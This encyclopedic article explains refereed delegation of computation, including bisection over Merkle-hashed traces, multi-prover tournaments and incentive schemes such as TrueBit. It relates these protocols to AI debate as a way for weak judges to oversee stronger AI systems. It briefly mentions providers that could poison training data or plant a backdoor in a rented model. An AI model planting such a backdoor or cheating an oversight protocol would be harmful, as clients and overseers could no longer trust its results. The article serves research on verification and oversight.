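# Refereed delegation of computation and its relation to AI debate

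## Outsourced computation and the weak referee

Refereed delegation of computation is a family of protocols that let a party with little computing power get the correct result of a large computation from several powerful parties it does not trust. The weak party is called the referee (or the client, verifier or judge), and the powerful parties are called provers. Each prover reports a result, and if the results differ, the referee questions the provers until it can tell whose is wrong. The protocol works as long as at least one prover is honest, even if the referee does not know which one. The idea comes from theoretical computer science of the late 1980s. It has the same structure as AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge weaker than either.

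A small company that wants to train a language model but does not own the hardware might rent computers from two providers and give both the same program, data and starting weights. Suppose the providers return files that differ. Ordinary graphics processors do not ensure that honest runs agree to the last bit, but if the company uses special software that does, the difference means at least one provider did not run the program as written. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes possible causes. A lazy provider might stop training early and send an approximate result, or a malicious one might poison the training data or plant a backdoor. Inspecting the billions of numbers in each file won't show the company who is at fault, and testing the models may not either, since both may write equally good prose.

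Rerunning the job takes as much computation as running it the first time, and the company rented computers because it couldn't do that much itself. Having a trusted third party rerun it doesn't help either because, as Arun and colleagues point out, a referee with that much capacity could have done the job in the first place.

Rerunning a small sample of the steps takes less computation but is a much weaker check. Suppose training takes a million steps and a provider tampers with one of them. A client that reruns a thousand steps at random has a one in a thousand chance of catching it. Checking later steps won't reveal the tampering, because each is computed correctly from a wrong starting point. Some schemes instead check the stretches of training where the weights changed most, but researchers have found practical attacks on these schemes.

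A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two providers. With more providers, it works only if most of them are honest. To outvote *t* dishonest providers, the client must hire 2*t* + 1, whereas refereed delegation needs only *t* + 1. The votes also may not be independent, since one owner can hold several accounts. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) sets aside the case of a cheating minority as uninteresting because a vote decides it, and models the case where at least half of the provers may cheat.

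A client can also use a single provider that supplies a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing such a proof takes at least ten thousand times as much work as the computation itself. For a network of 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, a proof for one training step took about fifteen minutes. Paying two providers for the same run therefore looks much cheaper.

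### What the protocol guarantees

Let *f* be the program, *x* its input and *T* the number of steps that *f* takes on *x*. The referee and all *k* provers know *f* and *x*. The provers can afford to run *f*, and the referee cannot. An honest prover follows the strategy that the protocol prescribes, which includes answering the referee's questions if a dispute arises. A dishonest prover may do anything, and dishonest provers may coordinate. The referee has no idea who is who. The guarantee is then:

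*For every input x, if at least one prover is honest, the referee outputs f(x) with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the other provers do.*

Here ε is a small error probability, zero in some protocols. The honest prover should also need little more than the *T* steps of the computation itself, since otherwise honesty would be impractical. The referee should need far fewer steps, ideally a number that grows with the length of the input and the logarithm of *T*. For a computation of a trillion steps, log₂ *T* is about 40.

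A method for settling disputes between two provers can be extended to more. With *k* provers, Feige and colleagues have the referee pick any two whose answers conflict, settle their dispute, discard the loser and repeat with those that remain. Except with a small probability of error, an honest prover never loses a dispute, so after at most *k* − 1 disputes only the correct answer is left.

The guarantee does not hold if every prover is dishonest. If all *k* return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it immediately. If their answers all differ, the protocol still exposes *k* − 1 of the provers, as Arun and colleagues note, but the referee accepts the last prover's output, which is also wrong, and finds no proof against that prover. The company in the example would therefore not be protected if it rented from two providers that both used the same tampered copy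 of its training program.

The guarantee also covers only the execution of a given program, so it doesn't establish that the training program produces a good model. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, observe that the known protocols suit fully specified, deterministic computations whose input the referee can read in full. They also mention another way to read the premise that one prover is honest, in which the two provers are opponents in a game that only one can win, and self-interest motivates honesty. Unlike the definition above, that reading needs an argument about incentives.

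### States, hashes and circuits

To settle a dispute, the referee looks at how the provers arrived at their results. The state of a computation is everything needed to continue it from a given moment. For an ordinary processor, this is the contents of its registers and memory; for the training run, it is the weights and the optimizer's running values. The trace is the sequence of states, one after each step. Consider a program that adds up 3, 5, 2 and 7. Its state is the running total and the place in the list, and the totals in its trace are 0, 3, 8, 10, 17. A second prover reports 18, with the totals 0, 3, 8, 11, 18. The two agree on 8 and differ at the next step, so the referee computes 8 + 2 and knows who is wrong without adding up the whole list. Checking steps at random works poorly because most steps in a wrong trace can be correct, as the second prover's last step, 11 + 7, is here.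 Two traces that start the same and end differently must go from agreeing to differing at some step, and binary search finds such a step without reading either trace in full.

A single state of a large model takes up many gigabytes, too much to send to the referee at every step, so the prover sends a hash of the state instead. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same fingerprint. Such pairs exist, because there are more strings than fingerprints, but finding one for SHA-256 by generic search would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A prover that has sent the hash of a state therefore cannot later pass off a different state as the original. Cryptographers call such a binding fingerprint a commitment.

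A Merkle tree lets a prover reveal one piece of the committed data without sending the rest. To commit to a state divided into eight blocks, the prover hashes each block and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, giving four hashes, then two, then one. This last hash, called the root, is the commitment. To reveal block 3, the prover sends that block and three hashes: the hash of block 4, the one covering blocks 1 and 2, and the one covering blocks 5 to 8. The referee hashes its way up from block 3 and compares the result with the root. The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks, so a million blocks require twenty 32-byte hashes, or 640 bytes.

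Some protocols, including several that need very few rounds of questions, instead treat the computation as a Boolean circuit, which is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates, without loops, that takes in bits and puts out bits. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the computation would take if every gate worked as soon as its inputs were ready. For example, computing the AND of eight bits takes seven two-input gates, which have depth seven if arranged in a row and depth three if arranged like a knockout tournament.

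### Proofs, oracles and complexity classes

In an interactive proof, a single untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier may toss coins and ask questions. Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and the prover claims that two socks differ in colour. The verifier shows the prover the socks, puts them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

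That small chance is the soundness error, the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. In the sock test no amount of computing power would help a cheat, so the soundness is statistical. Soundness is computational if it holds only against provers with limited computing power. Any protocol that relies on hash commitments has only computational soundness, since an all-powerful prover could find a collision and open one commitment in two ways. Competition between provers can give statistical soundness. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, gave a one-round protocol for two or more servers that has statistical soundness for a broad class of circuits. At the time, every known one-round protocol with a single server had only computational soundness.

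An oracle is a black box that answers questions in one step without showing how. Theorists use one to represent whatever they cannot write as a program. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an oracle to represent human judgment. The program is a plan in ordinary language, and each oracle query asks a person one specific question. For example, a procedure that finds the best of a hundred essays by asking a reader to compare two at a time is a program with 99 oracle queries. Only the reader can judge which essay in a pair is better, though anyone can check the rest of the procedure. The term can be confusing in the older papers, because Feige and colleagues call the provers themselves oracles.

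Four complexity classes mark how hard a yes-or-no question is as its length *n* grows:

- **P** holds the questions that a computer can answer in time polynomial in *n*, such as whether a number of *n* digits is prime.
- **NP** holds those for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a large Sudoku grid has a solution is one, because a filled-in grid is easy to check.
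- **PSPACE** holds those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of its typical problems ask who wins a game of limited length. Demaine (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, treats the board game Amazons, in which every move blocks a square for good, so that the game must end soon.
- **EXP** holds those that a computer can answer in exponential time, about 2 raised to a polynomial in *n*. Games without a limit on the number of moves, such as chess on ever larger boards, generally belong here.

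Each class contains the one before it. P is known to be smaller than EXP, but nobody has proved that any class is strictly larger than the one just before it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the first class as answers that are easy to compute and the second as answers that are easy to check.

The Sudoku question shows why it helps to assume that one prover is honest. When a single untrusted prover sends no solution, the referee learns nothing, because the prover may be withholding one. With two provers, one of them honest, the referee can conclude that the grid has no solution if neither sends one. Feige and colleagues begin with this protocol and go on to show that a polynomial-time referee can settle every question in PSPACE. Their provers have unlimited computing power, whereas the company's training run takes a feasible number of steps, though too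 many for the client.

### Origins

Feige and colleagues presented their model at CRYPTO in 1988, illustrating it with two lawyers who know a case thoroughly and a judge who has little time and cannot tell which of them is truthful. In *Making Games Short*, Feige and Kilian (1997) kept the provers' unlimited computing power and studied how few rounds of questions the referee needs. Between 2011 and 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum replaced these provers with rented servers. Their journal article *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) gives a protocol for any efficiently computable function, based on collision-resistant hashing, and describes a prototype called Quin that handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. Irving and colleagues came to AI debate in 2018 while trying to understand amplification, a training method in which a person answers a hard question by splitting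 it into easier ones for an AI system. Later theorists connected debate to the earlier work on referees, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both the 1997 and the 2013 papers among its forerunners.

AI systems now do research and programming tasks whose full output even an expert would struggle to judge directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls the oversight of such systems an increasingly urgent problem. Refereed delegation interested people working on this problem because the referee can be far weaker than the provers and still reach the right verdict, as long as one prover is honest.

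## Finding the first disagreement by binary search

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) turned the binary search over traces into a full protocol whose number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) restates it for an ordinary processor.

Their machine has a state *S*, registers included, that consists of numbered words of memory. A function STEP executes the next instruction, so *S*<sub>i+1</sub> = STEP(*S*<sub>i</sub>). The initial state *S*<sub>0</sub> holds the program and its input, and the program has halted once STEP no longer changes the state. *M*<sub>i</sub> is the root of a Merkle tree over the words of *S*<sub>i</sub>, and everyone knows *M*<sub>0</sub>. Two provers, A and B, run the program for *T* steps, and the protocol then goes as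 follows:

1. A and B each send the referee the hash of their final state. If the hashes match, the referee accepts that state, and either prover can reveal the output with a Merkle proof. If they differ, the referee sets *u* = 0, the latest step on which the provers are known to agree, and *v* = *T*, a later step on which they disagree.
2. The referee asks both provers for the hash of the state at *m*, the midpoint between *u* and *v*. If the hashes match, *m* becomes the new *u*. If they differ, *m* becomes the new *v*.
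3. The referee repeats this until *v* = *u* + 1. The provers now agree on the hash of the state before one particular instruction and disagree on the hash of the state after it.
4. The referee asks A for an access log of that instruction. The log lists every word that the instruction reads or writes, with its address, its value and a Merkle proof.
5. The referee checks the log, executes the instruction itself and works out the hash of the resulting state. If this is the hash that A gave, A wins. If it isn't, or if the log fails a check, B wins.

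The last two steps take little computation because one instruction reads or writes only a few words. To add two numbers, a processor might read the program counter, the instruction and the two numbers, then write the sum and the new value of the counter. The referee checks each word the instruction reads against the agreed hash. For each word the instruction writes, the referee checks the old value in the same way, replaces it with the new value and recomputes the hashes up to the root, using the same neighbouring hashes. This gives the correct new root because changing a word affects only the hashes on the path above it. The referee also works out for itself which addresses the instruction should access, and rejects a log that lists others.

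### A dispute over eight additions

For example, two provers might run a program that adds up 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. One prover is honest, while the other reports a running total of 15 instead of 14 at step 5 and carries the error through the remaining steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added | | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
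| Honest total | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |
| Cheat's total | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 26 | 32 |

The final states differ, so the referee asks about step 4. Both provers have a total of 9 there and their hashes match, so the first disagreement is in steps 5 to 8. The hashes differ at step 6, where the totals are 23 and 24, and at step 5, where they are 14 and 15. After three comparisons, the referee knows that the provers agree after step 4 and disagree after step 5.

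The cheat has to produce the access log for step 5. Suppose the memory holds the eight numbers, the running total and a counter of how many numbers the program has added. That makes ten words, which the provers pad with zeros to sixteen, so each Merkle proof consists of four hashes. In the log, the counter is 4, the fifth number is 5 and the total is 9. The referee adds 5 to 9, writes 14 as the new total and 5 as the new counter, and gets the hash of a state that contains 14. The cheat committed to a state that contains 15, so it loses. The log had five entries and twenty hashes, and the referee did one addition instead of eight.

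The search doesn't always find the first disagreement. A different cheat might report 15 at step 5, return to the correct totals at steps 6 and 7, and then report 32 at step 8. The referee finds agreement at steps 4, 6 and 7, then checks step 8 and finds that 25 + 6 isn't 32. It misses the false total at step 5, but it can expose the cheat at any step where the two sides agree on the starting state and disagree on the result.

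The number of rounds and the amount of data the referee receives grow slowly with the size of the program. Doubling the number of steps adds one round, so a program of about a million steps (2<sup>20</sup>) needs 20 rounds and one of a trillion needs 40. A memory of 2<sup>30</sup> eight-byte words holds about eight gigabytes, and opening one word takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. If the disputed instruction touches six words, the hashes in its log come to less than six kilobytes, and the 20 rounds of bisection add just over one more. The referee can therefore settle a dispute over a million steps and eight gigabytes of memory after receiving about seven kilobytes.

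### Why the honest prover wins

*Suppose that the program is deterministic and the referee knows M<sub>0</sub>. If one of the two provers is honest, the referee accepts that prover's result unless the other prover has found a hash collision.*

Throughout the search, the provers agree at *u* and disagree at *v*. This holds at the start and remains true because *m* replaces *u* only when the hashes at *m* match, and replaces *v* only when they differ. Each round halves the gap between *u* and *v*, so the search ends at a single step, from *u* to *u*+1. The honest prover got its hashes by running the program, so the agreed hash at *u* is the true one, *M*<sub>u</sub>. The cheat's hash for the next state, *I*, differs from the true hash *M*<sub>u+1</sub>.

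If the referee asks the honest prover for the log, every entry passes, and the referee's execution reproduces the real step and yields *M*<sub>u+1</sub>, so the honest prover wins.

If the referee asks the cheat, the cheat needs a log that passes every check and leads from *M*<sub>u</sub> to *I*. This log must contain a false value or neighbouring hash, because the instruction is deterministic and a log with only true ones would lead to *M*<sub>u+1</sub>. The referee's running hash is still correct up to the first false entry, so the cheat's path and the true path for that entry both lead up to the same root, though they differ somewhere below it. The two paths can be compared from the top down. On each path, the two hashes just under the root, joined together, give the root when hashed. If the cheat's pair differs from the true pair, two different strings have the same hash and the cheat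 has found a collision. If the pairs are the same, the comparison moves down one level along the path. Since the paths differ somewhere, the comparison must find a collision by the time it reaches the word itself.

*Light Clients for Lazy Blockchains* (2022) gives this argument in the usual cryptographic form, as an algorithm that runs the cheat as a subroutine and outputs a collision whenever the cheat gets a false Merkle proof accepted. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) uses the bound *t*²/2<sup>n</sup> for the chance of finding a collision, where *t* is the attacker's running time and *n* measures the strength of the hash function. With *n* = 256, a cheat that runs for 2<sup>80</sup> units of time, about a trillion trillion, succeeds with probability at most 2<sup>−96</sup>.

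The referee uses no randomness, so under these assumptions the protocol can fail only through a hash collision. The referee also keeps no secrets, and the proof holds even if the cheating prover knows in advance exactly how the referee will behave and can read everything the honest prover sends.

### What a cheat can try

A cheat that expects to lose might stop answering, so the referee sets a deadline for each answer and counts a missed deadline as a loss. An honest prover whose network connection fails at the wrong moment also loses, so "honest" here has to include being reachable. The deadline also has to leave enough time to recompute the state at the midpoint. A cheat can delay the result by using all the time allowed in every round. With 20 rounds of an hour each, the delay is most of a day.

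The cheat might also change its answers during the search. In the example, it has already committed to 24 at step 6 when the referee asks about step 5. It could now give the hash of the correct state, with 14, instead of the one with 15. The provers then agree at step 5, and the disputed step becomes the sixth, where 14 + 9 isn't 24. The cheat can therefore choose which step it loses on, but it can't take back the hash at *v*, which the referee has recorded and won't ask for again. Waiting for the honest prover's hash and copying it doesn't help either, since that only concedes that everything up to that step is correct.

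A lazy prover may not run the program and may send random strings as hashes. None of them will match the other prover's hashes, so the referee moves to the earlier half every time, asking about steps 4, 2 and 1 in the example, and ends up at the first instruction. The lazy prover must then show that the known initial state leads to its random string in one step, and it has no log that shows this.

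Provers can also disagree about when the program halts. A halted machine stays in the same state, so a prover who claims the program stopped early is claiming that the state repeats from some step on. In the honest trace, the state keeps changing after that step. The search finds a step where the two traces diverge, and the referee executes one instruction to check whether the state changes.

### What goes wrong without commitments

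In the example, the provers could send their running totals and counters, and the referee wouldn't need hashes. If the memory is large, they have to send a short summary of each state instead. The summary must bind the prover to a single state, which many natural summaries fail to do.

Suppose the provers summarize each state by adding the total and the counter. After step 4 both report 9 + 4 = 13. After step 5 the honest prover reports 14 + 5 = 19, and the cheat reports 15 + 5 = 20. The search works as before and arrives at step 5. The referee then asks the cheat to reveal the state behind the agreed summary of 13, and the cheat presents a total of 6 and a counter of 7, which also add up to 13. Because the counter is 7, the referee adds the eighth number, which is 6, and gets a total of 12 and a counter of 8. The new summary is 20, which matches the cheat's report, so the cheat wins.

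Asking both provers for their logs wouldn't fix this, because both logs would pass and the referee couldn't choose between them. In a program this simple, the referee could object that the counter must be 4 after four steps, but in a program with loops and branches, only the state shows which instruction comes next. A collision-resistant hash solves the problem.

Hashing also made the protocol simpler to run. According to Nehab and Teixeira, the earlier refereed games needed private channels between the referee and each prover, and collision-resistant hashing removed that need. Some one-round protocols use algebra instead of hashes.

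### The cost for the provers

While the provers agree, they do little more than run the program and hash the final state. In a dispute, they also have to hash earlier states. To do this, each prover keeps a copy of the state at *u* and runs forward from there to the midpoint. The first run takes *T*/2 steps, the next *T*/4, and so on, so together they take fewer steps than the original run. Keeping a copy of every state would take far too much storage, and restarting from the beginning in each round could mean running most of the program twenty times.

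Hashing can take more computation than running the program. Building a Merkle tree over 2<sup>30</sup> words takes about two billion hash evaluations, so building one in each of 20 rounds takes 43 billion, even if the program has only a million steps. For a program that short, it's better to build the tree once and update it after every write. Each update takes about 30 hashes, so a million writes add only 30 million. For a program of a trillion steps on the same memory, it's better to rebuild the tree each round. Building 40 trees takes about 86 billion hash evaluations, while updating after a trillion writes would take 30 trillion.

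The referee does so little work that it can run in a very limited environment, such as a blockchain. In *Dave* (2024), a protocol for that setting, the referee asks for a cryptographic proof that the disputed step is correct instead of executing the step itself. Producing such a proof for a whole computation would take far too much computing power, but here the prover only has to produce one for a single step.

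### More than two provers

Nehab and Teixeira describe a version for *k* provers in which the referee bisects among all the remaining provers at once, instead of settling disputes two provers at a time. The referee finds a step before which they all agree and after which they don't, asks each of them for a log, and discards those whose logs fail. This eliminates at least one prover each time.

However, an honest prover may have to take part in nearly *k* disputes. If anyone can join under as many names as they like, one cheat with a thousand accounts can force the honest prover through a thousand searches. This mainly delays the result rather than changing it, but a result that arrives months late may be useless to the client.

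In a knockout tournament with a thousand provers, the winner would play only ten matches, but a dishonest prover could get an honest one eliminated. Provers that report the same final state have nothing to dispute with each other, so the referee would have to let one of them play for the whole group. A dishonest prover could then report the correct result, volunteer to defend it and lose on purpose, for example by giving a nonsensical hash at step 3.

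Nehab and Teixeira solve this by having each prover commit to its entire trace at the start. Each prover builds another Merkle tree, whose leaves are the hashes of all the successive states, and sends the referee the root, which they call the computation hash. Provers with the same root form a team. They are bound to the same state at every step, so it doesn't matter which member answers. A member trying to sabotage the team can only give a correct answer or one that the referee rejects.

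The search now runs down the two teams' trees. At each node, the referee gets the two hashes below it from both teams and checks that each team's pair hashes to the node above. If the teams' left-hand hashes match, the first disagreement is on the right, so the referee goes right; otherwise it goes left. For the eight additions this takes three comparisons, as before. Unlike the earlier search, this one always finds the first step on which the two traces differ, because each team fixed its trace before the first question.

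The table gives Nehab and Teixeira's estimates of the work, omitting constant factors and the work of computing a single hash. The memory has *s* words.

| Protocol | Referee | Honest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Two provers | log *T* + log *s* | *T* + *s* log *T* |
| *k* provers, repeated elimination | *k* (log *T* + log *s*) | *k* (*T* + *s* log *T*) |
| *k* provers, tournament | log *k* (log *T* + log *s*) | *T* log *s* + log *k* (*T* + log *T* + log *s*) |

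The stronger commitment adds the term *T* log *s* because every prover must update its hash after every step, even if no dispute follows. Each prover must also store a tree with a leaf for each step. To reduce this work and storage, Nehab and Teixeira first have the provers commit only to widely spaced states. When two teams disagree about a stretch between two of these states, they commit to more closely spaced states within it, and so on down to single steps. If members of the same team submit different new commitments, the referee splits the team and holds a smaller tournament for that stretch.

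### Quin and later systems

Canetti and colleagues describe their protocol for a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer that reads and writes one tape cell at a time. To use it on real programs, they adapted it to x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers. In their prototype, Quin, the search narrows the dispute to a single x86 instruction, and the Merkle tree covers the memory of the running process. The client must therefore be able to execute any single x86 instruction from an access log. The bibliography of *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* lists two tools suited to this work: PyEmu, an emulator of 32-bit Intel processors written in Python, and DynInst, which inserts code into programs while they run.

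Quin took ordinary executables, so nobody had to rewrite a program to delegate it. Canetti and colleagues tried several parameter settings on cloud servers and concluded in *Refereed delegation of computation* that the protocol was practical, and efficient for both the client and the servers.

Nehab and Teixeira report timings for a much larger program on the Cartesi Machine, an emulator designed for the protocol of Canetti and colleagues. The program calculated the electricity bills of 100 households from a day of minute-by-minute meter readings. It ran under Linux, used standard tools such as Python and a database, and took 10,248,000,888 instructions. One honest prover faced 300 dishonest ones. Some changed a household's data just before the program checked its signature, some changed it just after, and some altered a bill after the program stored it.

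The honest prover won. On a single processor core, the program took 109 seconds without hashing and 250 seconds when the prover also hashed the state every 2<sup>24</sup> (about 17 million) steps. With eight cores, the run with hashing took 163 seconds. A match took about eight minutes on one core, and the full tournament of nine rounds took 128 minutes with all 301 provers sharing one 48-core computer. Nehab and Teixeira estimate that the tournament would take 72 minutes if each prover had its own core.

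Those figures leave out the slowdown from emulation. The baseline of 109 seconds was measured on the emulator and works out at under 100 million instructions per second, whereas a modern processor core running a program directly can execute billions. For a program like this one, this slowdown probably matters more than the hashing.

*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) addresses a different weakness in Quin. If the input changes even slightly, Quin's prover must run the whole program again, because a change in one place can affect the memory everywhere. That's a serious problem for a growing input such as the Bitcoin ledger, which was 14 gigabytes in January 2014 and gains a new block about every ten minutes. The VerSum system requires programs made up of functions without side effects, and its trace lists function calls and their results. When the ledger grows, the server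 reuses the parts of the trace from calls it has already made. In a dispute, the client finds the longest stretch on which two traces agree and computes the next entry itself.

VerSum could take in new Bitcoin blocks within seconds. But the server needed about 365 gigabytes of hashed data structures to track unspent transactions in the 14-gigabyte ledger, and programmers had to write in a style that many find restrictive.

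### Conditions on the program and its input

The proof assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same next state. If a program reads the clock, or if its result depends on which of several threads finishes first, two honest provers can produce different traces. The referee will then find a step on which they differ and reject an honest prover. The provers can use random numbers if they generate them from a seed that is part of the input. The Cartesi Machine is deterministic because it cuts the program off from every outside source of randomness, so the program goes through the same states on any computer.

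The referee must also know the hash of the initial state. It can compute the hash by reading the program and its input once, which may be a lot of work for a weak client if the dataset is large, or it can get the hash from somebody it trusts. It can't let the provers choose their own starting points, because the search needs a step on which they agree.

Finally, all the provers must use the same machine model, meaning the same instructions, memory layout and compiled program. Two honest provers who compile the same source code with different compilers will reach the same answer through different steps. If a dishonest prover then reports a false answer, the honest provers can't both defend theirs, because the referee can only check steps of one agreed program. The referee also needs its own implementation of every instruction, which is a reason to keep the instruction set small. *Specular*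 (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) notes that two widely used blockchain systems, Optimism and Arbitrum Nitro, even remove floating-point arithmetic.

Ye and colleagues warn against tying everyone to one compiled program. If it contains a bug, every honest prover reproduces the bug, no dispute arises, and the referee accepts a wrong result. Their system, Specular, instead defines the steps at a higher level, as instructions of Ethereum's virtual machine, which several independently written programs already implement. Provers can then run different software and still share a trace, and a bug in one program leads to a dispute with provers who run another. Adapting two existing programs, Geth and Erigon, required changing only 99 and 148 lines of code, respectively.

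## Deposits, rewards and collusion in place of an honest prover

Bisection exposes a false result only if another prover has run the program and will dispute that result. The proof that bisection works assumes that such a prover exists. In practice, the client may assume that an honest prover exists, rely on rivalry between the provers, or pay them to be honest, and different research results depend on each of these approaches.

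Canetti, Riva and Rothblum assume that at least one server is honest, both for the bisection protocol and for their one-round protocols. The guarantee doesn't depend on why that server is honest, and it holds even if the owners of the other servers don't mind losing money.

Rivalry between provers can replace the assumption that one of them is honest. In the refereed games that Feige and Kilian studied, one prover argues yes and the other argues no. Theorems about these games show that the prover on the true side has a strategy that beats any opponent with high probability. The right answer therefore wins with high probability if both provers want to win and can work out how, even if neither cares about the truth. AI debate relies on the same idea, since its training rewards each debater for beating the other. If rivals care only about winning, they also have no reason to collude, because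 one's gain is the other's loss. This no longer holds once they care about anything else. For example, running a program costs money, so both provers save money if neither runs it.

If computing costs money and nobody works for free, the client has to make honesty profitable. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, tried to do this with TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation from the Ethereum blockchain. They thought it unrealistic to count on even one participant being both honest and diligent, so they assumed instead that everyone maximizes profit. Payment guarantees less than an honest prover does, because it may not stop an attacker who is willing to lose money to get a false result accepted.

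### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose a solver posts a result and anyone may check it. Checking costs 1, and whoever exposes a wrong result receives 100. If a fraction *p* of results is wrong, a check earns 100*p* on average, so checking pays only when more than 1 result in 100 is wrong. If every result is right, a checker loses 1 each time and soon stops. Once nobody checks, solvers can cheat safely, and then checking pays again. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma.

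In the only equilibrium, the solver sometimes cheats and the checker sometimes doesn't check. Suppose a solver gains 100 when a wrong result is accepted and loses a deposit of 900 when a checker exposes it. Cheating breaks even when 10% of results are checked, because 0.9 × 100 = 0.1 × 900. If checking breaks even when 1% of results are wrong, then 0.9% of all results are wrong and accepted in equilibrium.

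A bigger deposit doesn't help much here. With a deposit of 9,900, cheating breaks even when 1% of results are checked, so the checkers cut back to 1%. The share of wrong results stays at 1%, and nearly all of them now get through. A bigger reward for the checkers helps more, because if exposing an error pays 10,000, checking breaks even when only 1 result in 10,000 is wrong.

When there are many possible checkers, each has even less reason to do the work. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) notes that assuming somebody else has verified a result is less work than verifying it, even when verification takes little work.

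Bitcoin has already had this problem. Its miners race to add the next block of transactions, and they are also supposed to check everyone else's blocks without pay. A miner who checks thoroughly may fall behind, but one who skips the checks may build on an invalid block. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame this dilemma for the fork of 4 July 2015, which temporarily disrupted the whole network.

### Planted errors

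A flat fee for checking wouldn't solve the problem, because a verifier could collect it without looking at the result. A bounty for errors motivates verifiers only if they expect to find some. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore have TrueBit create errors on purpose:

1. A lottery picks a solver, who has put down a deposit and published the hash of a secret random string.
2. The solver runs the program and commits to two hashes, one of the right result and one of a wrong result.
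3. The secret string and the hash of the next block on the blockchain together determine which result the solver must present. In about one task in a thousand it is the wrong one, and only the solver knows.
4. Verifiers, who have also put down deposits, check the result and decide whether to challenge it. They submit their decisions as hashes so that nobody can copy them.
5. The solver reveals the secret string. If the error was a planted one, the challengers share a jackpot and the client gets the right result from the other hash. If it wasn't, the solver and the challenger settle the matter by bisection, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

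Even if every solver is honest, at least 1 result in 1,000 is now wrong at first. Checking is profitable if the jackpot is more than 1,000 times the cost of a check. A $10 check needs a jackpot of $10,000, and because TrueBit pays out at most a third of its fund at once, the fund must hold $30,000. Clients keep it filled through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation. A $10 task would therefore cost another $50 to $500, a lot more than hiring a second prover to run it.

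The jackpot also attracts people who want it without doing the work. If the challengers divided it equally, a verifier could open ten accounts and claim ten shares. To prevent this, TrueBit halves the total payout for every additional challenge. A lone challenger receives the full jackpot *J*, but would receive only *J*/2 in total by also challenging from a second account. If there is one other, honest challenger, a verifier gets *J*/4 with one account and *J*/6 in total with two.

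An attacker can use this rule to drive away honest verifiers. The attacker checks tasks until a planted error turns up, then challenges it from a hundred accounts, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. The other verifiers see that checking no longer pays and leave, and the attacker then posts a false result that nobody checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that verifiers should pick tasks at random instead of guessing which are worth checking. With *n* open tasks and 5*n* honest verifiers, the chance that nobody checks a particular task is (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>5*n*</sup>, which is less than 0.7%.

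At those odds, cheating loses money on average unless a successful false result is worth more than about 147 times the deposit, which it could be for some contracts. Teutsch and Reitwießner concede that no system of penalties can deter every such attack, because TrueBit has no means of measuring how much a false result is worth to someone outside it.

Other people found more gaps after the design was published. A solver could publish the secret string early, which would show that the task had no planted error, and the verifiers would lose interest in checking it. Under the revised rules, a solver who does this forfeits the deposit, and half of it goes to whoever reports the leak. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops the planted errors and jackpots. It has several solvers work on each task and requires each of them to submit a result, so a lazy solver can't stay silent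 as a lazy verifier could in the original TrueBit.

### Two paid provers

The minimal refereed mechanism of Kong and colleagues pays two provers, Alice and Bob, without planting errors. Each privately sends the client the result, the number of steps the program took, and the root of a Merkle tree over the whole trace. If the reports match, the client pays both a modest fee that rises with the number of steps. If they differ, the client questions both provers in a procedure much like bisection, then pays a winner a far larger prize and a loser nothing.

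For example, running the program might cost 1, the fee might be 2 and the prize 10. Alice and Bob could agree in advance to send the same made-up report. The table gives their profits, Alice's first.

| | Bob runs the program | Bob sends the made-up report |
|---|---|---|
| Alice runs the program | 1, 1 | 9, 0 |
| Alice sends the made-up report | 0, 9 | 2, 2 |

Both prefer making up the report together to working honestly. But if Alice expects Bob to keep to the agreement, she earns 9 by secretly running the program and 2 by keeping to the agreement herself. If she expects Bob to run the program, she earns 1 by doing the same and nothing by lying. Bob is in the same position, so both run the program. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would gain by cooperating but each does better by betraying the other, in this case by telling the truth.

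The reports then match, and the client only has to compare them. According to Kong and colleagues, earlier schemes that used the prisoner's dilemma needed a client that could occasionally run the whole program. Their scheme needs a client that can handle a dispute in time proportional to log *T* + log *S*, where *S* is the memory the program uses. Hashing the trace multiplies the provers' work by about log *S*, and the client pays for this extra work. A client with many programs can save nearly half of the total cost by giving most of them to only one prover.

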